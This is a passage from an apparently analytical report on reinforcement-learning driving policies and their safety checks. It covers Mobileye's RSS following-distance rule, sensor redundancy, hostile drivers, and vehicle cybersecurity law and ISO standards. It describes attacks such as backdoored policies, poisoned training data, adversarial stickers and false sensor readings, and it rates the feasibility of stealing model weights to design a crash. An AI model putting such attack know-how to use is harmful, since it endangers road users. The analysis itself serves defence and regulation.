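Engineers can reduce this variance by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic. If a simulator makes the circumstances of the one-in-a-billion crash a million times more common, the crash happens once in 1,000 drives. A penalty of 1,000 then has the same effect on the average as the original penalty, and the variance falls from 10⁹ to about 1,000. Engineers can also use dense rewards, which grade every moment of a drive, so that the policy loses points for a near miss as well as for a crash. Huawei does both, with generated traffic and a reward for keeping a safe margin.

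This approach works well on benchmarks. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes policies trained entirely in synthetic traffic by self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among each other. The policies came close to the best published scores on planning benchmarks without training on them. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Plus, a developer of self-driving lorries, explains that self-play is used because dangerous encounters are rare. However, benchmarks are far too small to verify a crash rate of one in a billion.

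The reply also depends on the simulator generating the dangerous circumstances, because training can't penalize the policy for a type of crash that never occurs in simulation. Using dense rewards depends on a policy with few near misses also having few crashes, which may not hold for unusual crashes that give little warning.

The simulated traffic also has to react realistically to a policy that reinforcement learning keeps changing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a hypothetical simulator that predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly. If a new version of the policy occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not reproduce their confusion, because the old policy never caused it.

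More recently, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, proposed judging a model by its worst type of scenario instead of its average performance:

choose the model that minimises the largest value, over all scenarios s, of [average error across variations of s]

If a model always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist, but only one scene in a million contains one, the failure adds only a millionth to the average error. The new measure counts the failure in full, which is appropriate when an attacker can choose the scenario. Mobileye's tool for finding such failures, Meteor, uses a vision-language model to describe each one, then searches for or generates similar scenes. It might therefore miss a patterned sticker that reliably causes the model to fail but doesn't resemble anything a person would describe.

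### Learned choices within fixed limits

The 2016 design does not rely on the reward for safety. A learned policy chooses what the paper calls Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A conventional planner, which does not learn, then chooses the path for the next second:

choose the path with the lowest cost, given the Desires, among paths that satisfy the safety limits

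If the policy decides to give way to a car, for example, the planner aims for its own vehicle to reach the point where their paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the car does. If it would arrive only 0.2 seconds after the car, the path's cost rises by 0.3. The planner can still choose that path if it is better in other respects. But it cannot choose a path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position, whatever the policy decides.

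Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design in a simulated "double merge", where cars join from both sides and many need to cross to the other side. They trained the policy first by imitation and then by self-play. One group of cars learned while another kept its policy fixed, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. The software was proprietary, and they call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment and give no crash rates.

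The limits in this version also depended on predictions of where other vehicles would go. A hostile driver could make such a prediction wrong by changing course.

### A safe following distance

The 2017 paper introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which replaces those predictions with assumptions about the worst that other road users might reasonably do. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

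For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the worst case begins when the car in front brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The following car takes a response time ρ to react and may even accelerate during it. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe gap is the distance the following car covers minus the distance the front car covers:

safe gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

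Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time, b_min is its minimum braking, and b_max is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s.
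- It then needs 31²/8 ≈ 120.1 m to stop.
- The front car stops in 30²/16 ≈ 56.3 m.

The safe gap is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 m. If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car uses the fact that, when the gap first becomes too small, there is still just enough room to stop.

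The software makes this calculation separately for each nearby road user and applies the strictest result. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² but the calculation for the car ahead requires braking at 4 m/s², the software brakes.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives an independent, computer-checked proof that the following-distance rule prevents collisions. The proof holds only under the rule's assumptions about braking and response time, so the paper also derives monitors that detect when a simulated car departs from the model.

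### A false gap

RSS offers protection against a policy's bad decisions, whether they come from a backdoor, a flaw in the reward or a scene missing from training. For example, when the backdoor that made a traffic controller accelerate into the car ahead was triggered, the RSS rule on following distance would have required braking instead.

The rule does not protect the car against a false measurement. If the true gap at 30 m/s is 70 m and the sensors report 80 m, the rule approves a gap that is 9 m too short. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds exactly as the formula assumes, they collide at about 31 km/h. However, the low value of b_min, 4 m/s², happens to leave room for this error, because the rear car could avoid the crash by braking at 4.3 m/s², which any car in good condition can do on a dry road.

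At lower speeds the same error is much more dangerous. With both cars at 10 m/s, the safe gap is about 14 m. If the sensors overstate the gap by 10 m, the rule permits a true gap of 4 m. In the worst case the rear car would then have to brake at nearly 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The altered images in the openpilot road test caused an error larger than 10 m.

The rules fail to catch other false readings. If the sensors miss a vehicle completely, the system has no gap to check. None of the five rules tests whether a speed-limit sign is genuine.

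The rules may even help an attacker who wants the car to brake. Because the software applies the strictest limit, one false vehicle close ahead is enough to trigger braking, even if the learned policy would have ignored it. The rule on following distance doesn't stop a policy from braking needlessly either, since it makes the car behind responsible for keeping its distance.

### Independent sensors

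Mobileye's answer to sensor errors is to have at least two independent systems detect each object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing for a target of one fatality in 10⁹ hours. If two systems fail independently, each can fail as often as once in 32,000 hours, because the chance that both fail in the same hour is then:

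(1/32,000)² ≈ 10⁻⁹

Testing a failure rate of one in 32,000 hours takes roughly 100,000 hours, whereas testing one in 10⁹ directly would take billions.

An attacker can make one system fail on purpose, and this changes the calculation. If a patch reliably deceives the cameras but leaves the radar unaffected, the chance of failure during that hour rises from one in 10⁹ to one in 32,000. That would still be excellent protection. If the attacker can also deceive the radar, the calculation gives no reason to expect the system to be safe.

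How the car combines the readings also matters. Averaging a true radar distance with a false camera distance still gives a false result, as in the openpilot tests. Using the shorter distance would prevent an attacker from hiding a vehicle by deceiving only the camera, but a phantom in either system could then make the car brake. Requiring both systems to agree before braking would prevent a phantom in one system from triggering the brakes, but an attacker could then hide a vehicle by deceiving either system. Mobileye's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes a more elaborate arrangement called Primary/Guardian/Fallback, which handles disagreements between subsystems and fails only if two of them fail at once.

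Not every Mobileye product has this protection. The annual report lists two independent sensing subsystems for Chauffeur, a planned system that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. SuperVision, the most advanced driver assistance system Mobileye sells, uses 11 cameras with optional radar, so a car without the radar depends on cameras and an attentive driver.

### Hostile drivers and the cost of caution

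RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash and compensates for other people's reasonable mistakes. It does not promise that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot stop another driver from ramming it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), an independent logical analysis, notes that the rules lead to zero accidents only if all cars follow them, and a hostile driver can refuse to.

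For instance, such a driver could brake harder than the rules assume. If the front car in the 30 m/s example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a 79 m gap is about 11 m too short. As before, the rear car could make up the difference by braking slightly harder than its minimum.

A driver can delay the car without breaking the law. If someone moves into the space ahead of it and leaves a gap of 40 m, the car has to drop back by about 39 m, which takes about 20 seconds at 2 m/s below the speed of the traffic. Anyone who repeats this every 20 seconds can hold the car at that lower speed indefinitely. In heavy traffic, ordinary drivers might do the same without meaning any harm.

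Engineers could shorten the gap by making less cautious assumptions. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the safe gap at 30 m/s.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Values used above | 79 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 19 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 103 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 135 m |

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long and keeps a gap of 79 m, a lane carries about 1,290 cars an hour at this speed, compared with 1,660 if drivers keep a two-second gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values in the safety rules because those values determine what drivers may assume about each other. Publishing the values would also show an attacker exactly which assumptions to violate, though a patient observer could probably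 estimate the values anyway.

### Runtime checks beyond Mobileye

RSS is a runtime check, which tests decisions while the car is driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, cites earlier work on "simplex" architectures, in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a complex one approaches a dangerous state. It also cites PURSS, a proposal to make RSS account for uncertainty in perception. PURSS could help if an attack makes the perception network visibly less certain, but it would help less if the network is wrong with high confidence.

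The experimental evidence from outside Mobileye comes mostly from tests of simpler checks. In the CARLA patch trial, TCP's route check used GPS data, which the patch could not alter, to block the steering attacks. Openpilot's command limits were much less effective because they do not account for surrounding traffic. RSS would be stricter because it compares each command with the distance to other vehicles, but without a separate sensor it would have used the same falsified distance.

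Neither experiment tested a reward-trained planner constrained by RSS. A useful test would run the same planner with and without the rules, using both accurate and falsified readings in each case, and count needless braking as well as collisions.

### Reinforcement learning in Mobileye's products

Mobileye now uses reinforcement learning on a large scale. In January 2026, its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, told investors about a self-play method called Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI). According to Mobileye's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call*, ACI trains the company's planning engine in simulators that can produce a billion hours of driving overnight.

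That figure is plausible. The OpenGigaflow simulator runs 10.5 million steps a second on a computer with eight graphics processors. If each step represents a tenth of a second of one car's driving, the computer simulates about 8 million hours of driving in an eight-hour night, so about 120 such computers could simulate a billion. According to the 2017 paper, demonstrating a fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take a billion hours of driving, but the paper also explains why simulated hours cannot simply replace real ones.

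Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) explains that ACI places cars, pedestrians and buses on maps of real roads and simulates what the car's perception software would report about them, without generating camera images. This lets Mobileye simulate rare, dangerous encounters far more often than they occur in real traffic. Mobileye also models the errors of its perception software so that the policy can cope with them on the road. This might make the policy less sensitive to small false readings, but an attacker can choose errors that ordinary noise would almost never produce.

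Because the planner receives a description of the scene instead of raw images, a camera attack has to cause an error in the perception software before it can affect the planner. A hostile driver can influence the planner directly by changing the scene. ACI gives its simulated road users millions of possible behaviours, which should help against such drivers, although self-play left KataGo with exploitable gaps.

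Mobileye is adding a slower model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer blocking a lane. Larger versions could run in the cloud. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the model changes the car's priorities, for example by discouraging overtaking, but does not issue steering or braking commands. A cloud connection would add another point of attack, but the fixed safety layer would still apply, so interference would be more likely to cause a delay or a detour than a crash.

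It is less clear whether any car on sale already uses a reward-trained planner. Shashua called ACI the "first ever productization" of an academic technique, and the annual report lists it among the company's newest innovations. But Mobileye's *Reinforcement Learning Researcher*, an undated job advertisement, describes work on a learned planning system that has "never been deployed at this scale before" and that complements classical planning. Mobileye (2025) said in October that SuperVision and Chauffeur test vehicles contained major parts of its next-generation AI software. None of these statements identifies a car on sale with an ACI-trained planner.

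The evidence for RSS in customers' cars is stronger. The annual report says that RSS constrains SuperVision's driving decisions, and that Mobileye had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems to Zeekr, Polestar and other brands by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Mobileye (2026) still described RSS as foundational to its safety architecture for vehicles. SuperVision went on sale in 2021 and receives updates over the air, so Mobileye could introduce a reward-trained planner in existing cars and constrain it with the same rules.

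## Vehicle cybersecurity law

Mobileye can choose its own safety rules, but to sell cars in the European Union, a carmaker must also satisfy a public authority that they are protected against attack. The main law, UN Regulation 155, does not mention machine learning. It plainly covers tampered updates and stolen models, but provides little guidance on stickers on the road or drivers who exploit the policy's predictable behaviour.

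### Approval before sale

Under type approval, an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), applies to any car with at least one electronic control unit. Fifty-eight parties applied it in June 2023, according to *UN R155* (2023), a page on the vehicle rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. In the EU, the regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and existing types since July 2024.

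The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which means the procedures and responsibilities it uses to find and treat risks. The system has to cover development, production and the years afterwards, until no car of that type is still running. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then:

- carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, including risks from suppliers and external systems
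- put proportionate protections in place
- test whether those protections work
- equip the car to detect attacks and to record data for investigating them.

The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on risks that the assessment rated high. It must refuse approval if the assessment or the testing is inadequate. Once the cars are on sale, the manufacturer must watch for new attacks, deal with them "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. The authority can withdraw the certificate, and the manufacturer may then lose its vehicle approvals too.

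*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval. Manufacturers must pass security requirements on to their suppliers. A carmaker that buys a trained policy from a company such as Momenta is therefore responsible for risks in training that it may never have seen.

A device added by the owner, such as comma.ai's, fits this scheme badly because the carmaker did not supply it. In April 2026 the UK proposed a separate approval route for components and add-on units, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A working group was still developing the proposal in May.

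### What the threat list covers

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. The table compares the list with the attacks discussed so far.

| Attack | Closest entry in the annex | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered software update | Compromised update procedures, or software altered before the update | Plain |
| Extraction of the weights or their key | Extraction of proprietary software and cryptographic keys | Plain |
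| False steering commands inside the car | Malicious messages on the internal network | Plain |
| Altered sensor data | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Plain |
| Light, sound or radio aimed at a sensor | Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" | Partial |
| Backdoor in a purchased model | Supplied software "engineered to enable an attack" | Partial |
| Poisoned recordings or altered reward | Insider attack on back-end servers | Weak |
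| Copying a policy by watching the car | None | Not named |
| Stickers and false signs | None | Not named |
| Hostile driving | None | Not named |

The entry on sensors gives the example of a magnet disturbing a gearbox sensor. Its wording is broad enough to cover altered camera images, although the drafters apparently had simpler sensors in mind. For some kinds of data manipulation, the annex suggests comparing information from different sources. The openpilot tests suggest this is also sensible advice for driver assistance.

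Poisoned training is harder to match to a listed threat. The entry on insiders concerns servers "related to vehicles in the field", which would include a server that sends out updates but perhaps not the computers that train the next policy. The entry on supplied software covers a model that a vendor has deliberately backdoored, but the protection listed for it is good development practice, which does little to help a carmaker find a hidden trigger.

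A false road sign resembles another entry, "accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source", but that entry is about communication channels. Its prescribed remedy is to verify that messages are authentic, which a car can do for a radio message by checking its digital signature but not for a painted sign, which has none.

A manufacturer might argue that stickers and hostile driving fall outside the regulation, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and a sticker leaves the camera and computer working as designed. However, the assessment must cover the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk", and researchers had shown by 2019 that stickers can misdirect a production car. Reading the regulation to include such attacks fits its purpose better, but the text lets the manufacturer decide which unlisted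 risks are relevant and leaves it to the authority to challenge that decision.

### Rating the theft of a driving model

Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but does not prescribe a method. Most of the industry uses the method in ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering published in 2021. The Vehicle Certification Agency considers the regulation and the standard closely matched. An engineer using the standard identifies an asset and the damage its loss would cause, traces the paths an attacker could take, rates how feasible they are, and combines feasibility with damage to determine the risk.

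Suppose the asset is the weights of a driving policy, which the engineer wants to keep secret. If they were stolen, a rival could use the model, causing the carmaker a major financial loss. Someone could also use the weights to design a camera attack that causes a crash and severely harms people. The standard requires companies to rate harm to road users and lets them add harm to themselves. Regulation 155 defines risk to include both kinds of harm.

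To get the weights, an attacker would have to obtain a computer from a wrecked car, gain privileged access, recover the key, decrypt the weights and work out how to run the network. Researchers have followed part of a similar path with Tesla's computers. To cause a crash, the attacker would also have to design a pattern and place it on a road, and both the driver and the car's other software would have to fail to correct its effect.

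An example scheme in the standard gives points for each difficulty, so a higher total means a less feasible attack. The scores below are illustrative and not Tesla's.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Inside knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights, with no published method | 17 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| Steal the weights, following a published method | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
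| Cause a crash, starting without the weights | 19 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 38 |
| Cause a crash, with the weights available online | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |

A total of 25 or more counts as very low feasibility, and 14 to 19 counts as medium. On the standard's example scale from 1 to 5, publishing a method raises the risk of theft from 1 to 3, and posting the weights online raises the risk of a crash from 2 to 4. The theft affects safety mainly by making a different attack easier.

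These results are quite sensitive to the time estimate. The scheme gives 4 points for work that takes up to a month and 17 for work that takes up to six months. If designing the camera attack takes two months instead of one, its total rises from 14 to 27 and the risk falls from 4 back to 2. An auditor can confirm that the engineer followed the method but may have little basis for judging which estimate is right.

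Under the standard, a carmaker can treat a risk by avoiding, reducing, sharing or retaining it. The carmaker could reduce the risk of theft by keeping the key in hardware that software cannot read, which also fits the annex's advice on storing keys. For the risk of a crash, it would be wiser to assume that the weights will eventually leak and to add a source of information that the camera attack cannot alter. The carmaker could then retain the remaining risk and record why. Because Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep the assessment current, the carmaker should repeat the exercise when someone publishes a new method.

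### When a retrained policy needs new approval

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer needs a second certificate, for its update management system, and must protect updates against tampering. The original text from the UN (2021) defines software as "digital data and instruction", so a new set of weights appears to count as new software even if the program code has not changed.

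Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects any approved system and, in particular, whether earlier test results still cover the modified vehicle. If the change leads to an extended or new approval, the manufacturer changes the identification number that links the car's software to that approval. It must record its reasoning and whether it asked an authority to approve the update.

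This works well enough for a conventional program, because an engineer who corrects the wording of a warning can usually show that the steering code is untouched. If a carmaker retrains its policy to cope with a hostile cut-in, the sensors, top speed and list of features stay the same, but the retraining could also change how the car enters a roundabout. The earlier test results are for the old policy and may not hold for the new one.

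Regulation 156 sets no threshold for how much a policy may change before the authority must test it again. The manufacturer makes the first judgement and must notify the authority of modifications that affect technical performance. The authority can then accept the change or ask for a further test report. A sensible approach would be to run the old and new policies through the approval scenarios and treat any material difference as a reason to retest.

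Requiring a full retest after every retraining would delay security fixes, leaving customers exposed to exploitable weaknesses the carmaker has already found. But if the carmaker alone can decide that retraining is minor, the cars on the road will gradually diverge from the version that was approved.

A secure update channel also does not protect against a backdoor introduced during training. The regulation requires suitable checks of how the software functions, but these may not include the input that triggers the backdoor.

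In November 2025, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts vehicle regulations, voted for a new series of amendments to Regulation 156 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025). An action plan from the same month, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, called for a numbering system for approvals extended after software updates and a review of how updates affect existing approvals. A later paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, still treats as unresolved how the identification numbers should apply to cars already on the road.

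### Driver assistance under Regulation 171

Regulations 155 and 156 apply to a car's software generally. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect in September 2024 and specifically covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The driver remains responsible, and the system must monitor the driver's engagement, give warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond.

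Several of its requirements would help against attacks. The manufacturer must take effective measures against unauthorised changes to hardware and software, which would cover devices that unlock a restricted feature. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the assistance system may not switch it off while driving. However, the clause does not require emergency braking to have its own sensors, and separate sensors made the difference in the openpilot tests.

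Some of the wording offers less protection than it appears to. The system must "aim to avoid or mitigate" a crash if it detects a risk of collision, but an attack that hides a vehicle prevents the detection. The rules on speed could help an attacker, because the system must automatically lower the car's current maximum speed when it determines that the speed limit has fallen below it. A convincing false sign could therefore slow the car, although the regulation lets manufacturers ask the driver to confirm the change first and requires any change of speed to be controllable.

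Approval involves an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale. Manufacturers may also use simulation if they can show it is credible. This process gives the authority more direct evidence about driving than Regulation 155 does, but the tests mainly cover ordinary traffic and system limits, not attackers looking for weaknesses.

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed proposed amendments that would allow driver assistance systems to perform manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. The council calls the technology risky. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative also had reservations, saying the changes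 might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

The working party sent this draft to a vote in June 2026. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of an adopted amendment, so the draft would not have been in force by early December even if the vote succeeded. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes another proposal, which would extend hands-off driving to motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

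These changes matter for security because a driver who must confirm an overtaking manoeuvre has a reason to check the next lane, and removing that step leaves more of the decision to the policy. Hands-off driving may also slow a driver's response to a steering attack, and the successful attacks in CARLA took only about a second.

### Auditing the process or the model

Critics can fairly object that this system examines a company's processes more closely than the model it sells. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes Regulations 155 and 156 as "audit based", with interviews and a review of management systems. Regulation 155 sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed and doesn't require anyone to train an adversary against the finished policy.

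This problem is worse because authorities concentrate their tests on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rated high. A manufacturer that underestimates the risk from road stickers may therefore face fewer questions about them, and a rating can easily fall by two points, as the worked example shows.

Regulators can point first to the testing that Regulation 155 requires. The authority must check protections on an actual vehicle, and the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has separate procedures for auditing the company and assessing the vehicle. Regulation 171 is deliberately technology-neutral, and according to its introduction, a combination of audits, physical tests and monitoring makes up for situations that no single test covers. Annual reporting under Regulation 155 also lets authorities learn about attacks that were unknown at the time of approval.

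It makes sense for the law to require a process rather than a fixed list of attacks to test. A list would soon go out of date, and developers might train their policies to pass it, much as KataGo learned to resist one attack and then lost to another. But the law can be more specific about what the process must include. An authority could ask each manufacturer to commission new attacks on every major version of the policy and to report the results, including those for stickers and hostile driving. Regulation 155 does not appear to prevent an authority from asking for this now.

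Authorities may also differ in how much they demand. They must tell each other about their methods and minimum performance levels, which should reduce the differences. Germany nevertheless reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority certified the management system and another approved the vehicle. In May 2026 five countries proposed that a single authority do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK had warned in April of major consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities.

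### Automated driving and the EU AI Act

The World Forum adopted a regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. It requires a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The framework does not cover assisted driving (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). A Level 2 car could run much the same driving policy as a driverless one and still be subject to different rules, on the assumption that its driver is paying attention.

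Driverless services also create a risk that Regulation 155 does not address well. The UK has pointed out that a fleet operator is the manufacturer's customer, not its supplier, so the duties concerning suppliers do not apply to it. An intruder in the operator's systems could still send unauthorised requests to the cars.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to naming the attacks that Annex 5 leaves out. Its cybersecurity article for high-risk systems mentions poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. Most of the Act does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the European Commission must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing certain future rules under vehicle law.

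The arrangement spares carmakers two approval systems for the same software. It also means the Act's list does not bind them until the Commission turns it into vehicle rules. For now, a carmaker could reasonably use the list to fill the gaps in its own risk assessment.

### China's mandatory standards

China, where Huawei and Momenta sell their systems, has its own mandatory standards. The cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 2028. It requires a management system, as Regulation 155 does, but it also specifies technical requirements for the vehicle and tests to check them, so it leaves less to the manufacturer's own assessment. A companion standard, GB 44496-2024, covers software updates.

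In September 2025 China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2. The draft covered systems from single-lane assistance to navigation through cities, and would require driver monitoring and tests on tracks and roads. The ministry proposed applying it to new vehicle types from January 2027.

Prescribed tests give an authority direct evidence about the product, which answers part of the criticism of Regulation 155. They provide less evidence about deliberate attacks. Also, if developers train a reinforcement learning policy on the published test scenarios, it could become very good at them without improving much elsewhere.

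### The United States and foreign suppliers

The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, none of which requires a cybersecurity management system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes voluntary cybersecurity guidance and can act against a safety defect after sale. In 2015, for example, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. The openpilot investigation also came after sale, and only after people had died.

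The US government does restrict some technology in advance, based on its origin. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule bans certain software in connected passenger vehicles from model year 2027, and certain communications hardware from model year 2030, if China or Russia owns, controls or can direct the supplier. Starting with model year 2027, the rule also bars manufacturers with sufficient ties to either country from selling connected cars that contain the covered technology, even if they build the cars in the United States.

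Regulation 155 treats a supplier as a source of risk that a carmaker can manage through contracts and checks. The Commerce Department's rule is based on the assumption that a hostile government could compel the supplier to cooperate regardless of the contract, so the department does not need to find a flaw in the software before banning it. This reasoning has some force because backdoors in large networks are hard to detect. But the supplier's nationality is a crude guide to risk, since a dishonest employee or an intruder could plant a backdoor at an American company too.

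The rule only partly covers Level 2 cars. It covers software for connectivity, such as mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, in any connected passenger car. It covers driving software only if the system can perform the entire driving task, which means Levels 3 to 5. An American carmaker could therefore still use a Level 2 driving policy from a Chinese supplier if the policy is separate from the banned connectivity software and the carmaker is not itself subject to the ban.

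The rule restricts the software that receives an over-the-air update, but not the Level 2 driving policy that the update delivers. A trigger on the road could activate a backdoor in that policy without any connection to whoever planted it. If the carmaker later offered a Level 3 version, the ban would cover the same supplier's driving software.

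## Safety standards for machine learning in cars

Approval authorities audit a carmaker's safety work, but the methods for that work come largely from voluntary standards. The main ones for a learned driving policy are ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, all from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These standards deal with accidents, and a deliberate attack can be missed by both them and the cybersecurity assessment, with nobody clearly responsible for it.

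### One misread sign

ISO 21448 gives the example of a car on a motorway whose emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The cause of the mistake determines which standard applies.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failing memory chip that corrupts the camera image or a programming error that mixes up two labels. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets out the first steps. Engineers list hazards such as unwanted braking and rate each one by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well the driver could control the result. They then set safety goals and work out measures to meet them. The standard does not cover how well a system performs when it works as designed.

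ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards that arise when the chip and the code work correctly but the network isn't accurate enough, for example to tell a sign from the back of a lorry. The standard calls the limited accuracy a performance insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. Engineers look for such conditions, change the design or restrict the feature, and test it in known and unfamiliar scenarios. They also set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, and monitor the cars after sale. The standard covers driving automation Levels 1 to 5 and includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a hands-free system steers.

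ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers causes of failure within the AI component. One such cause could be that the training and test images both included few road signs on bends.

| Why the car braked | Main standard | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty chip altered the image | ISO 26262 | Detect the fault and switch the function off |
| The sign resembled a lorry | ISO 21448 | Make radar confirm the obstacle |
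| The training images lacked signs on bends | ISO/PAS 8800 | Set a new data requirement, retrain and retest |
| Someone put a patterned sticker on the sign | Unclear | Depends on which team takes responsibility |

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse excludes actions intended to cause harm. An overview table in ISO (2022) assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. But a sticker can fool a car's perception system without tampering with its electronics. The safety team could therefore leave the problem to the security team because it is an attack, while the security team could leave it to the safety team because it is a perception problem.

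The same table places the insufficiencies of AI algorithms and the effects of other road users within ISO 21448, so safety engineers have good grounds to fix the network's weakness no matter who or what exposes it. They would still need the security team's help to rate the hazard. Under ISO 26262, a hazard gets a lower rating if the dangerous situation is rare, but an attacker can create a rare situation on purpose.

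### What the AI standard leaves open

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) contains few detailed requirements, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It mainly helps each company build an assurance argument for its own project. It covers data, testing, monitoring after sale, retraining, and confidence in the software tools used for development, which presumably include training simulators.

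Its guidance on deriving requirements for machine learning assumes supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. The example argument in the draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 does too. A carmaker that refines its policy with reinforcement learning has to work out equivalent guidance and arguments for itself.

The standards cover rewards only briefly. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper about language models in cars, finds only a few short sections on value alignment, or making a system pursue what its designers actually want. One suggested method is reward modelling, in which a trained network scores behaviour. The subject deserves more space for reward-trained policies because their behaviour depends so much on the reward.

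ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already divided the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for each AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this has not been done for Level 3 systems. The division is probably harder still for an end-to-end model, in which one network performs most of the driving functions.

The specification does offer a way to account for attacks. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving safety requirements partly from weaknesses that emerge during operation. If researchers report a sticker that fools the car, the carmaker could require the next version to resist such stickers.

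### The York method and its adaptation to reward

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a more concrete procedure from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages, each with a template for part of the final argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence that a developer has to produce.

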